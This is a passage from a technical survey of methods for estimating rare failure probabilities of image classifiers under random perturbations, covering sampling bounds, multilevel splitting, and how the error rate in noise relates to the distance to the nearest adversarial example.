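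The table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with standard training. "Cleared" images are those for which PRoA's test showed, at 99.99% confidence, that the failure probability was below 5%.

| Perturbation | Correct at every grid point | Cleared by PRoA | Random accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 26.9% | 32.0% | 76.8% |
| Shift up to 30% of image size | 62.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
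| Scaling from 70% to 130% | 45.4% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Gaussian blur up to 3 pixels wide | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.1% |

The strict counting rule probably lowers the figures in the middle column. For a second ResNet-18, trained on attacked images, PRoA certified 15.4% of images under rotation, although the network classified 16.5% correctly at every angle on the grid. On ImageNet, PRoA used an average of 2,420 to 9,950 random draws per image, depending on the network and the perturbation.

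### Extrapolating from the size of the change

Counting failures can't support a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ without tens of billions of draws. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to do it with 6,000 by measuring how far each perturbation moves the class probabilities. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability. The label can change only if Z reaches d, and for any positive number t,

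P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

This follows from Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of a non-negative quantity exceeding a given value is at most its mean divided by that value. The program estimates the mean of exp(tZ) from 200 draws and picks the t that gives the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the largest bound and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

An average of 200 draws can miss rare, large values of Z that dominate the true mean. Suppose d is 0.3, and Z is 0.05 for all perturbations except one in 10,000, for which it is 0.5. The true probability of a change larger than d is 10⁻⁴. The 6,000 draws have a 55% chance of including no such change, in which case the program reports a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ or less.

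Pautov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about equal to its mean. Under that assumption, 100 draws per estimate are enough for their guarantee. In the example, at t = 100, the standard deviation is about 100 times the mean, and the same formula requires a million draws. Without the assumption, 6,000 draws without a failure support a bound of 0.05% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, but not a bound close to 10⁻¹⁰.

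On 500 CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10°, the method gave an upper bound on failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6% of images and below 10⁻⁴ for 71.0%. The network classified 73.4% correctly at all 20 angles on a grid. When both scale and brightness varied, 10.4% of images had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every grid point. At least one image was therefore misclassified at a grid point despite having a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Both results can be correct only if the failing region around that point is extremely small.

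### Bounding the probability without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound from the network's weights instead. Verifiers already produce linear functions that bound the scores throughout a perturbation set. For one wrong class, write such a bound on the margin score as b + Σ aᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. In the worst case every change has size ε and pushes the score upwards, so the bound reaches b + ε Σ|aᵢ|. If the changes are random, independent and symmetric around zero, most of them cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

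P(failure) ≤ exp( −b² / (2ε² Σ aᵢ²) ), if b is below zero

Adding the results for all wrong classes bounds the total failure probability.

In the earlier linear example of the stop sign, b is −1.5 and every aᵢ can be taken as 0.02. Changes of 8/255 that all push upwards cause a failure, but under random changes of at most 8/255, the formula puts the failure probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

In a real network, the linear function must stay above the score for every perturbation in the set, including extremely unlikely ones. Part of the resulting slack goes into b, where random cancellation can't reduce it. If b reaches zero, the formula gives no information.

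Weng and colleagues compared the largest noise limit at which they could guarantee a correct answer for every perturbation with the largest at which they could guarantee one for 99.99% of perturbations. On a two-layer handwritten-digit network with 20 units per layer, relaxing the guarantee raised the limit from 0.02746 to 0.04912, or 78.9%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the limit rose from 0.00189 to 0.00209, or 10.6%. Lowering the requirement from 99.99% to 5% of perturbations raised the CIFAR-10 limit only to 0.00210, so slack in the linear bound, rather than the noise, kept it low.

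The formula requires independent pixel changes. PROVEN also covers Gaussian noise, including correlated noise, but less rigorously. The experiments set the noise so that each pixel stays within the limit about 99.7% of the time. With independent noise, all 784 pixels of a digit image stay within the limit at once only about 12% of the time. The linear bound may not hold if any pixel exceeds the limit.

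### Many perturbations of one image, or one of each of many

All these methods estimate or bound the failure probability of a single image. With the same number of draws, a tester could instead apply one random perturbation to each of many images, which estimates the mean failure probability over the distribution of images. Mu and Lim prefer to report this average. They justify it with the tower law, by which averaging over perturbations for each image and then over images gives the same result as averaging over images and perturbations drawn together.

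With n independently drawn images and m perturbations of each, the estimate of the mean has variance

Var[p(X)]/n + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]/(nm)

where X is a randomly drawn image. More perturbations per image shrink only the second term. Recall model A, which fails on 0.1% of perturbations for every image, and model B, which always fails on 0.1% of images. One perturbation of each of 3 million images gives about 3,000 failures for either model and a relative error of about 1.8%, but can't tell the two apart. A thousand perturbations of each of 3,000 images can. Model A then fails about once per image, whereas model B fails 1,000 times on each of about three images. The cost is a much worse estimate of model B's average, with a relative error of about 58%, because it depends on how many of the bad images happen to be among the 3,000.

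The meaning of the zero-failure bound also depends on whether the draws come from one image or many. If three million random perturbations of one image cause no failures, the failure probability for that image is below one in a million at 95% confidence, but the result doesn't bound the probability for any other image. If each perturbation is applied to a different image, the same bound applies to the mean failure probability across images, and a few images might still fail under every perturbation. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images of handwritten digits, so one perturbation of each with no failures supports a mean below 0.03% at the same confidence. More perturbations of the same images can't lower that bound without further assumptions, because if a model always failed on 0.03% of images, there would still be a 5% chance that the test set contained none of them.

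## Multilevel splitting for rare failures

If a model fails on one random perturbation in a billion, direct sampling needs about 10¹¹ draws to estimate that probability with a 10% error. The model answers correctly on nearly all of those draws, and direct sampling counts each as zero, ignoring the margin score that measures how close the model came to failing. Multilevel splitting uses these scores to move samples step by step towards failure, and estimates the rare probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

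Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea of multilevel splitting in 1951, in a paper on estimating how many particles get through a material. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version called subset simulation in 2001, and engineers have since used it to estimate how often structures fail.

The tester picks a series of rising levels for the margin score, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with the last one at zero. A perturbation that reaches one level has also reached every lower one, so

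p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

Suppose all angles from −30° to 30° are equally likely, and the invented stop sign has a margin score of −0.9 or more only between 20° and 30°. Then one sixth of the angles reach −0.9. The model fails on 2.4 of those 10 degrees, or 24%, so the failure probability is 1/6 × 24% = 4.0%. Direct sampling can easily estimate a probability of 4%, but splitting helps when failures are much rarer. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine factors of 0.1, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each one.

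### The adaptive algorithm

Good levels are hard to guess in advance, so Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version that sets them from the samples. The tester supplies the number of samples N, a fraction ρ, the number of moves M and a minimum probability P_min. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw N perturbations independently from the perturbation distribution.
2. Run the model on each perturbed image and sort the samples by margin score, highest first.
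3. Set the level L to the score in place ρN, or to zero if that score is above zero.
4. Divide the number of samples that score at least L by N, and multiply the running estimate of p by the result.
5. If the running estimate is below P_min, stop and return zero.
6. Draw N new samples, with replacement, from those that scored at least L.
7. Apply M random moves to each new sample.
8. If L is below zero, go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the running estimate and the samples, which are now all failures.

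With ρ = 0.1 and no tied scores, step 3 keeps the best tenth of the samples, so every factor except the last is 0.1. Step 6 then refills the set with about ten copies of each survivor. Step 7 moves the copies so that they differ, because identical copies are useless.

These are Metropolis–Hastings moves. Each one proposes a small random change to the perturbation and either accepts it or leaves the sample where it was. If the noise is uniform and the proposal is as likely to go one way as back, the rule is simple: accept if the new perturbation is still in the perturbation set and its margin score is at least L. In general, a proposal from δ to δ′ that meets the level is accepted with probability

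min( 1, P(δ′) g(δ | δ′) / (P(δ) g(δ′ | δ)) )

where P is the density of the perturbation distribution and g(δ′ | δ) is the density for proposing δ′ from δ. Under this rule, the samples keep the distribution that random perturbations would have if the tester threw away all those scoring below L, while the copies drift apart.

Small steps separate the copies slowly, and large ones mostly land below the level and are rejected. Webb and colleagues aim for an acceptance rate of about 23%. After each round, they halve a sample's step size if its acceptance rate was below this target and multiply it by 1.02 if the rate was above it.

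They added step 5 to the older algorithm. If a model is worst-case robust on the image, no sample reaches zero, so without a minimum probability the algorithm would run forever, with its levels rising towards the highest score in the set.

### Cost, variance and bias

Take p = 10⁻⁹, ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. Nine factors of 0.1 bring the running estimate to 10⁻⁹. Each round of moves takes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10⁷ model runs, so nine rounds take 9 × 10⁷, or roughly 10⁸. (About half the time, slightly fewer than a tenth of the samples fail at the ninth level, and the algorithm needs a tenth factor close to 1.)

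If the samples at every level were independent, the squared relative errors of the factors would add up:

(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − P_k)/(N P_k) = 9 × 0.9/(10,000 × 0.1) = 0.0081

Here, multilevel splitting gives a relative error of 9%. Direct sampling needs about 1.2 × 10¹¹ draws for the same precision. At 0.003 seconds per model run, splitting takes about three days and direct sampling takes almost 12 years.

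The advantage depends on how rare the failures are. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities with the same settings.

| Failure probability | Idealised relative error | Model runs for splitting | Direct draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.2% | 30 million | 370,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.7% | 50 million | 22 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.3% | 60 million | 190 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.0% | 90 million | 120 billion |
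| 10⁻¹⁵ | 11.6% | 150 million | 7.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Direct sampling needs fewer model runs than splitting until p falls to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, because splitting uses 1,000 runs for each new sample. Subset simulation uses only one run per new sample, because each survivor starts a chain of 1/ρ moves and every position along the chain counts as a sample. The example would then take about 10⁵ runs instead of 10⁸, but the error would be larger than 9% because neighbouring positions on a chain are similar.

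Even after 1,000 moves, copies of the same survivor may remain similar. If the 10,000 samples at each level after the first were only as informative as 1,000 independent ones, the relative error in the example would be 27%.

A larger ρ reduces the variance but adds levels. With ρ = 0.5, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 30 levels, and the idealised error falls to 5.5%. The variance falls by a factor of 2.7, but the number of model runs more than triples, so the two settings are about equally efficient in theory.

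An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that adaptive splitting is unbiased if the moves sample each conditional distribution perfectly and the margin score has a continuous distribution. In practice, the moves sample these distributions imperfectly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *SCARCE* that adaptive subset simulation has a bias of order 1/N, which can be positive or negative.

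Webb and colleagues measured the bias on problems where direct sampling gave a reliable answer. Varying N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 increased the bias, especially for rarer failures, and made the results depend more on the number of moves. They chose ρ = 0.1.

### Comparisons with direct sampling and certificates

In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already determined that, of the 500 properties the network should satisfy, 172 can be violated and 328 can't. For each property, they compared splitting, with the settings from the example above, to 10¹⁰ direct draws.

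Splitting and direct sampling both estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 properties that hold. Direct sampling also estimated zero for eight of the 172 properties that can be violated, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling. The two estimates agreed where violations were common enough for direct sampling to measure them well.

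The true failure probabilities were unknown in the image experiments, so direct sampling was the only check. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on ten images, using uniform noise of several sizes. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, and 5 × 10⁹ direct draws took about 20 minutes. The two methods agreed at the larger noise sizes, where failures were common enough for direct sampling to count. For MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values and needed more moves, so splitting, unlike direct sampling, is affected by dimension.

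The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. Only 300 samples fitted in memory at once. An estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for five million direct draws. The estimates again matched direct sampling where a comparison was possible. With 300 samples and ρ = 0.1, the idealised relative error at p = 10⁻⁹ is 52%, which is small enough to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁷ but not from 2 × 10⁻⁹.

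Webb and colleagues also compared splitting with certificates while training a small MNIST network to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. They tested 50 images at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with P_min set to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The network was already robust on most images at 0.1 before this training. The training reduced the failure probability at 0.2, but at 0.3 the network's robustness started to fall after about 20 passes through the data. Certificates couldn't show these changes because computing them at 0.2 or 0.3 took more memory than the graphics processor had. Even at 0.1, they couldn't be computed until the 32nd pass.

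Splitting estimates a failure probability of zero for every image on which the model is worst-case robust, so the share of images with a zero estimate is an upper bound on the share that is robust. Certificates give a lower bound on the robust share. Webb and colleagues say that lowering P_min can make their upper bound arbitrarily tight, but this holds only if the samples can reach every failure.

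### Replacing one sample at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, test whether p is below a limit using a variant called the last-particle algorithm. Each step removes only the sample with the lowest margin score and replaces it with a copy of another sample. The algorithm then tries t moves on the copy, rejecting any that would bring its score to or below that of the removed sample. Each step multiplies the estimate of p by 1 − 1/N.

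In the ideal case, where every replacement is independent of the other samples, the number of replacements needed before all samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. Here N is the number of samples and p is the failure probability, so rarer failures take more replacements to reach on average. The tester chooses a limit p_c and an error rate α, then calculates a number m such that a model with a failure probability of p_c or more has at most probability α of needing more than m replacements. The model passes if the lowest score is still below zero after m replacements.

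With two samples and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the mean at the limit is 46 steps, and an error rate of 1% requires m = 64. At 40 moves per step, the test takes about 2,560 model runs. Direct sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure to support the same claim. Because m depends on the logarithm of the limit, lowering the limit to 10⁻³⁰ raises m to only 167.

This guarantee is non-asymptotic in N, so it doesn't require a large number of samples, but it does require enough moves. Tit and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the ideal case exponentially fast as the number of moves t grows, but the proof doesn't show whether 40 moves are enough for a particular network.

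Using two samples also makes the test strict. A model with a true failure probability of 10⁻¹⁴ passes the 10⁻¹⁰ test only about 54% of the time. With 20 samples it almost always passes, but m rises to 512. Two samples are even less suitable for estimating p. Each step halves the estimate, and at p = 10⁻⁹ a run typically takes 41 steps, which gives an estimate of 2⁻⁴¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The average over many runs is still 10⁻⁹, because a few runs end early and give much larger estimates.

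Tit and colleagues estimate that their last-particle algorithm takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the method of Webb and colleagues, based on typical settings of 2 samples and 50 moves against 1,000 samples and 1,000 moves. Most of this difference comes from accepting a less precise estimate and making fewer moves. To estimate p = 10⁻⁹ with a 9% error and 1,000 moves per replacement, the last-particle algorithm would need about 2,570 samples and 53 million model runs, compared with about 90 million runs for Webb and colleagues' method. The last-particle algorithm also has to run its steps one after another, whereas Webb and colleagues' method can move thousands of samples at once on a graphics processor.

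Tit and colleagues compared the statistical test with the verifier ERAN on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a probability limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. All 107 cases that ERAN proved safe passed the test, but so did nine that ERAN had found unsafe. The researchers say the limit was not low enough to exclude those nine. The result would be the same if the samples never reached the failures. Repeating the test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it gave identical answers in ten repetitions.

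The table shows their results for four MNIST networks under uniform noise, with a limit of 10⁻³⁵. The certificates come from DeepPoly, a fast verifier with loose bounds.

| Largest change per pixel value | Images that passed | Images with a certificate | Time for the test | Time for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 99% | 82% | 1.04 s | 5.69 s |
| 0.03 | 97% | 62% | 1.03 s | 5.92 s |
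| 0.06 | 93% | 28% | 1.00 s | 8.13 s |
| 0.1 | 85% | 22% | 0.96 s | 8.84 s |

At a limit of 0.1, 63% of images passed without a certificate. Some may be robust and others may have failures rarer than 10⁻³⁵, but neither method can measure how many are in each group. The 15% that didn't pass have failures, because the test stops early only once it has samples that the model gets wrong.

The same test works on full-size photographs. On 100 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly, with a failure probability limit of 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged 1,037 to 1,537 model runs per image, or 15 to 34 seconds. Testing the same limit directly at 95% confidence needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws without a failure. For noise of up to 0.02 per pixel value, 71% of images passed with MobileNet and 81% with ResNet-50. At 0.06, the figures were 50% and 59%.

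### Using gradients and attacks

All the moves described so far propose a random change and then check whether the margin score stayed high enough. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) describes an estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which earlier rare-event methods for classifiers did not use.

Webb and colleagues and Tit and colleagues both suggest replacing the random walk with Langevin or Hamiltonian moves, which use gradients. A Langevin move adds a push along the gradient to the random step. A Hamiltonian move treats the sample like a rolling ball and follows its path for many small steps, so the sample can travel far in a single move. Long paths need many slow gradient computations, so *Efficient Subset Simulation using Hamiltonian Neural Network enhanced Markov Chain Monte Carlo* trains a second network to speed them up. Gradient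 moves save time only if they reduce the number of moves enough to make up for the extra time each one takes.

Importance sampling, which uses no levels, draws from a different distribution that produces more failures, then weights each draw to correct for the change. To measure the stop sign's failure probability, a tester could draw angles only between 25° and 30°. The model fails on 48% of them, and since this interval is a twelfth of the full range, the estimate is 48%/12 = 4.0%. The tester has to know where failures occur, and Tit and Furon (2024) use attacks to find them in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. Their method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they acknowledge that it depends on the attack's success and can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

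### How splitting can give a wrong answer

If the model also failed on the stop sign near −29°, the tester who drew angles only between 25° and 30° would miss those failures and couldn't tell from the results. Splitting is safer because it starts from the whole perturbation distribution, but it can miss a failure region in a similar way.

Suppose a model has two failure regions. One has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the margin score rises gradually towards it. The other has a probability of 10⁻⁷, but the score around it is low and rises abruptly at its edge. With 10,000 initial samples, the chance that any lands in the second region is about 0.1%. If none does, the algorithm follows the gradual slope, and the rising levels exclude the low-scoring area around the second region. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁹, which is about 100 times too low.

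If one initial sample lands there, it survives every level and its copies multiply tenfold each time. After three levels they make up a tenth of all samples, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴. The average over many repetitions is about 10⁻⁷, the correct value. But a tester who repeats the run 30 times has a 97% chance of getting 30 similar estimates that are all 100 times too low. The narrow error bars that Webb and colleagues obtained from 30 runs therefore can't rule out a missed region.

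Direct sampling provides a partial check. In this example, 30 million direct draws would find the second region about 95% of the time, with a third of the computation of the splitting run. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) addresses the problem by refining a set of sampling distributions from level to level, since methods built around a few likely failure points can miss others. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues) instead bases importance sampling on "dominating points", the most likely points of a failure set.

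Samples can also get stuck within a single region. When the part of the perturbation set above the current level is narrow, most random-walk proposals land outside it. The copies stay close together, and the next factor reflects a few survivors rather than all the perturbations above the level. Doubling M and checking whether the estimate changes can reveal this problem. On CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues' estimates stabilized as M increased, and the rarest failures needed the most moves.

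The method also needs a margin score that rises as samples get closer to failure. If the tester can see only the model's label, every correct answer has the same score. Step 3 then sets the level to that score, all samples reach it, and the factor is 1. The running estimate never falls, so the algorithm continues until a sample fails by chance. Rounding can cause the same problem if the tester computes the margin from class probabilities and a confident network gives exactly 1 and 0. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 can disable a gradient attack, but it doesn't affect splitting, which uses only the order of the scores.

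An estimate of zero can therefore mean that the model has no failures, that it has some with a total probability below P_min, or that the samples didn't reach them. The 3/N bound from direct sampling holds whatever the shape of the failure set, but the much smaller bounds from splitting hold only if the moves explore the set well, and this usually can't be proved. A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the algorithm returns examples of them.

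### Learning the score from failures

SCARCE, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the score that guides the samples. They argue that traditional subset simulation needs a hand-made score, and that making a good one requires knowing where the failures are. SCARCE passes each perturbed image through a second network, the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training separates the embeddings of failures from those of correct answers. A formula that the paper calls a ruler then scores how close a new embedding is to those of known failures. The levels, resampling and moves work as before.

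One measure of closeness to failure is how far an embedding lies along the line from the average correct answer to the average failure. Another is the distance to the cluster of failures, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. Wang and colleagues screened 13 such measures on 50 MNIST images and tested the five best on 100 others. For comparison, they drew a million random perturbations of each image.

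| Method | Mean estimated failure probability | Mean absolute error | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (the reference) | 0.403% | | 1,000,000 |
| Traditional subset simulation | 0.964% | 0.572 percentage points | 447,160 |
| SCARCE, five rulers | 0.402% to 0.403% | 0.0011 to 0.0015 percentage points | 660,820 to 714,960 |

The error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of traditional subset simulation, but that baseline was very inaccurate. Direct sampling with 670,000 draws per image would have an average error below 0.008 percentage points, more than 70 times smaller than the baseline's. Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's overestimate to a threshold at which perturbations were counted as failures too early. This mistake can't occur in Webb and colleagues' method, because the threshold for the margin score is exactly zero.

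The test also provides little evidence about rare failures. Failures occurred at an average rate of 0.4%, which is high enough for direct sampling, and SCARCE saved only about a third of the million runs. Rarer failures would make the ruler harder to build, because it is trained on examples of failures. A high ruler score also indicates only that an image resembles known failures. The tester has to run the classifier to check whether it gets the image wrong, whereas a margin score of zero or more shows that it does.

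Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true probability, provided that no level's estimate is too high on average. At δ = 5%, this allows an estimate up to 20 times too high. The inequality gives a lower bound on the true probability, δ times the estimate, although the paper's appendix calls the reported probability a "statistically valid upper bound". It doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, an error that would make a model look safer than it is.

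## How the error rate in noise relates to the nearest error

If the boundary between a model's right and wrong answers is nearly flat around an image, the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies determines the distance to the nearest error, which is the misclassified image closest to the clean (unperturbed) one. This relation explains how a model can classify most noisy copies correctly and still fail under a tiny, well-chosen change. Some estimators use the relation in reverse, calculating a rare failure probability from an error that a gradient attack has found.

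Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Because the Gaussian noise has no cut-off, some error always exists, and the worst-case question is how far away the nearest one is.

### The formula for a linear classifier

Suppose the margin score is a linear function of the pixel values, with weights w. The score is −m for the clean image, and a perturbation δ adds w·δ, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. The failure set is then a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest path from the clean image to the boundary runs along w and has length r = m/|w|, where |w| is the length of w.

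Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The sum w·δ is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ|w|. The model fails when the sum reaches m, so its error rate in noise, μ, is

μ = P(w·δ ≥ m) = Φ(−m/(σ|w|)) = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The length of the noise depends on the number of pixel values, d, which doesn't appear in this formula. The squared length of a noise sample is a sum of d terms that average σ², so a typical sample has length σ√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, and noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54.

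| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.79 | 7 |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through the case of a 1% error rate in noise, where the nearest error is 0.23 away. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in the image, moves each value by 0.0042, or about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes the nearest error only 2.6 times as far away.

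The noise can be so much longer than the distance to the boundary because only its component along w changes that distance, while the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary. The component along w has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels. In three dimensions, a 1% error rate still puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, but a typical noise sample is only 0.17 long.

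### Random directions and the √d law

Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2015 that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to √d. The half-space formula gives the same result. Noise with σ = r has a typical length of r√d and causes errors Φ(−1), or 16%, of the time, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that causes an error before errors become common. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 images and about 390 for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

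*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. It measures how far an image must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is r divided by |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between that direction and w. In high dimensions, |cos θ| is usually around 1/√d, but it varies a lot. For a two-class linear model, the median distance is about 1.5r√d, and for one direction in twenty the distance is more than 16r√d.

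They also study a "semi-random" case, in which an attacker can combine m randomly chosen directions in any proportions. On average, those directions capture a share m/d of the squared length of w, so the nearest error the attacker can reach is at a distance of about r√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, that distance is only about ten times r.

For curved boundaries, the result requires a limit on curvature. At each point of the boundary, take the largest ball that touches it there and fits entirely on one side, and use the smaller of the two sides' balls. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is R, and the curvature κ is 1/R. The condition is

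κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × m/d

where ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. It applies separately to the boundary with each wrong class that is close enough to matter. If it holds, the nearest error within the m directions is, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m), apart from factors that are close to 1 when m is large.

The factor m/d reflects how far the image must move. At a distance L from the point where a flat surface touches a ball of radius R, the gap between them is about L²/(2R). With L = r√(d/m), this gap is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/(2m). On CIFAR-10, R must be about 60r when m is a tenth of d, but more than 15,000r for a single random direction.

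The prediction r√(d/m) was accurate for all four networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested on 1,000 images each. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.01 times the prediction when m was a quarter of d, and 1.04 to 1.10 times when m was a hundredth of d. This comparison doesn't extend to a single random direction, where the curvature condition is strictest. The researchers plotted two-dimensional slices instead of measuring the curvature, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked almost flat except where the boundaries of two wrong classes met.

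### Tests on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on three CIFAR-10 networks (one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images) and two ImageNet networks (one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error, which the formula predicts is 2.33σ away.

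Most images were close to the predicted line. The network trained on attacked images deviated most from it, and its errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are upper bounds, which may explain some of the excess.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The formula then puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of the noise patterns that had caused errors. A single pattern had a typical length of 2.77, but the average had a length of only 0.33, and the network still misclassified the clean image when it was added. Averaging cancels the differences between the patterns and leaves the component that many of them shared, which pointed towards the boundary.

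Training on noisy images and training on attacked images both increased the amount of noise a model tolerated and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, while attack training had more effect on distance. Several published ImageNet defences that only disabled gradient attacks did not make models more robust to noise. A noise test needs no gradients, so it could have revealed the problem before stronger attacks did.

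Training on noisy images didn't eliminate errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Many images were affected. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, which implies an error within a distance of 0.31 of the image if the decision boundary is flat.

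### A bound for failure sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds without any assumption about the boundary. If the failure set has probability μ below 50% under the noise, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A half-space reaches this limit exactly, and every other shape is at least as close to the typical noisy image. More generally, for any distance t,

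P(a noisy image is within t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

Ford and colleagues compared five networks against this limit, running PGD for 200 steps from each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. The median distances from the noisy images to the nearest errors found were close to the maximum possible at the measured error rates. The errors could therefore be much farther from noisy images only if these networks made fewer errors in noise.

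The inequality bounds distances from noisy images to the nearest error, but the clean image can be much farther from an error or much closer. Suppose a model fails on every image more than 5.71 from the clean one and on no others. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 pixel values, noise lengths cluster so tightly around 5.54 that only 1% exceed 5.71. The median noisy image is then about 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times the half-space distance.

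Suppose instead that the model fails only inside a tiny ball 0.05 from the clean image. Noise almost never lands in the ball, so the error rate is practically zero even though an error is very close. An error rate in noise therefore indicates how close a clean image is to failure only if there is separate evidence that the boundary is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues conclude that models won't be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust to average corruptions, but for attacks on clean images, that conclusion also depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

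### Where the half-space picture breaks down

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception, an MNIST network trained on attacked images. It withstood small pixel changes better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise. It classified 78.2% of images correctly at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% under random black-and-white "pepper" noise. Anyone screening defences by their accuracy in noise would have wrongly rejected this one. The network had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but can't undo large ones.

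A model with many classes has several boundaries, and the errors found by adding noise may not lie across the nearest one. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

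The relation is also specific to noise. Training a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images improved its accuracy under most kinds of noise and blur, but its accuracy on the most severe contrast changes was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

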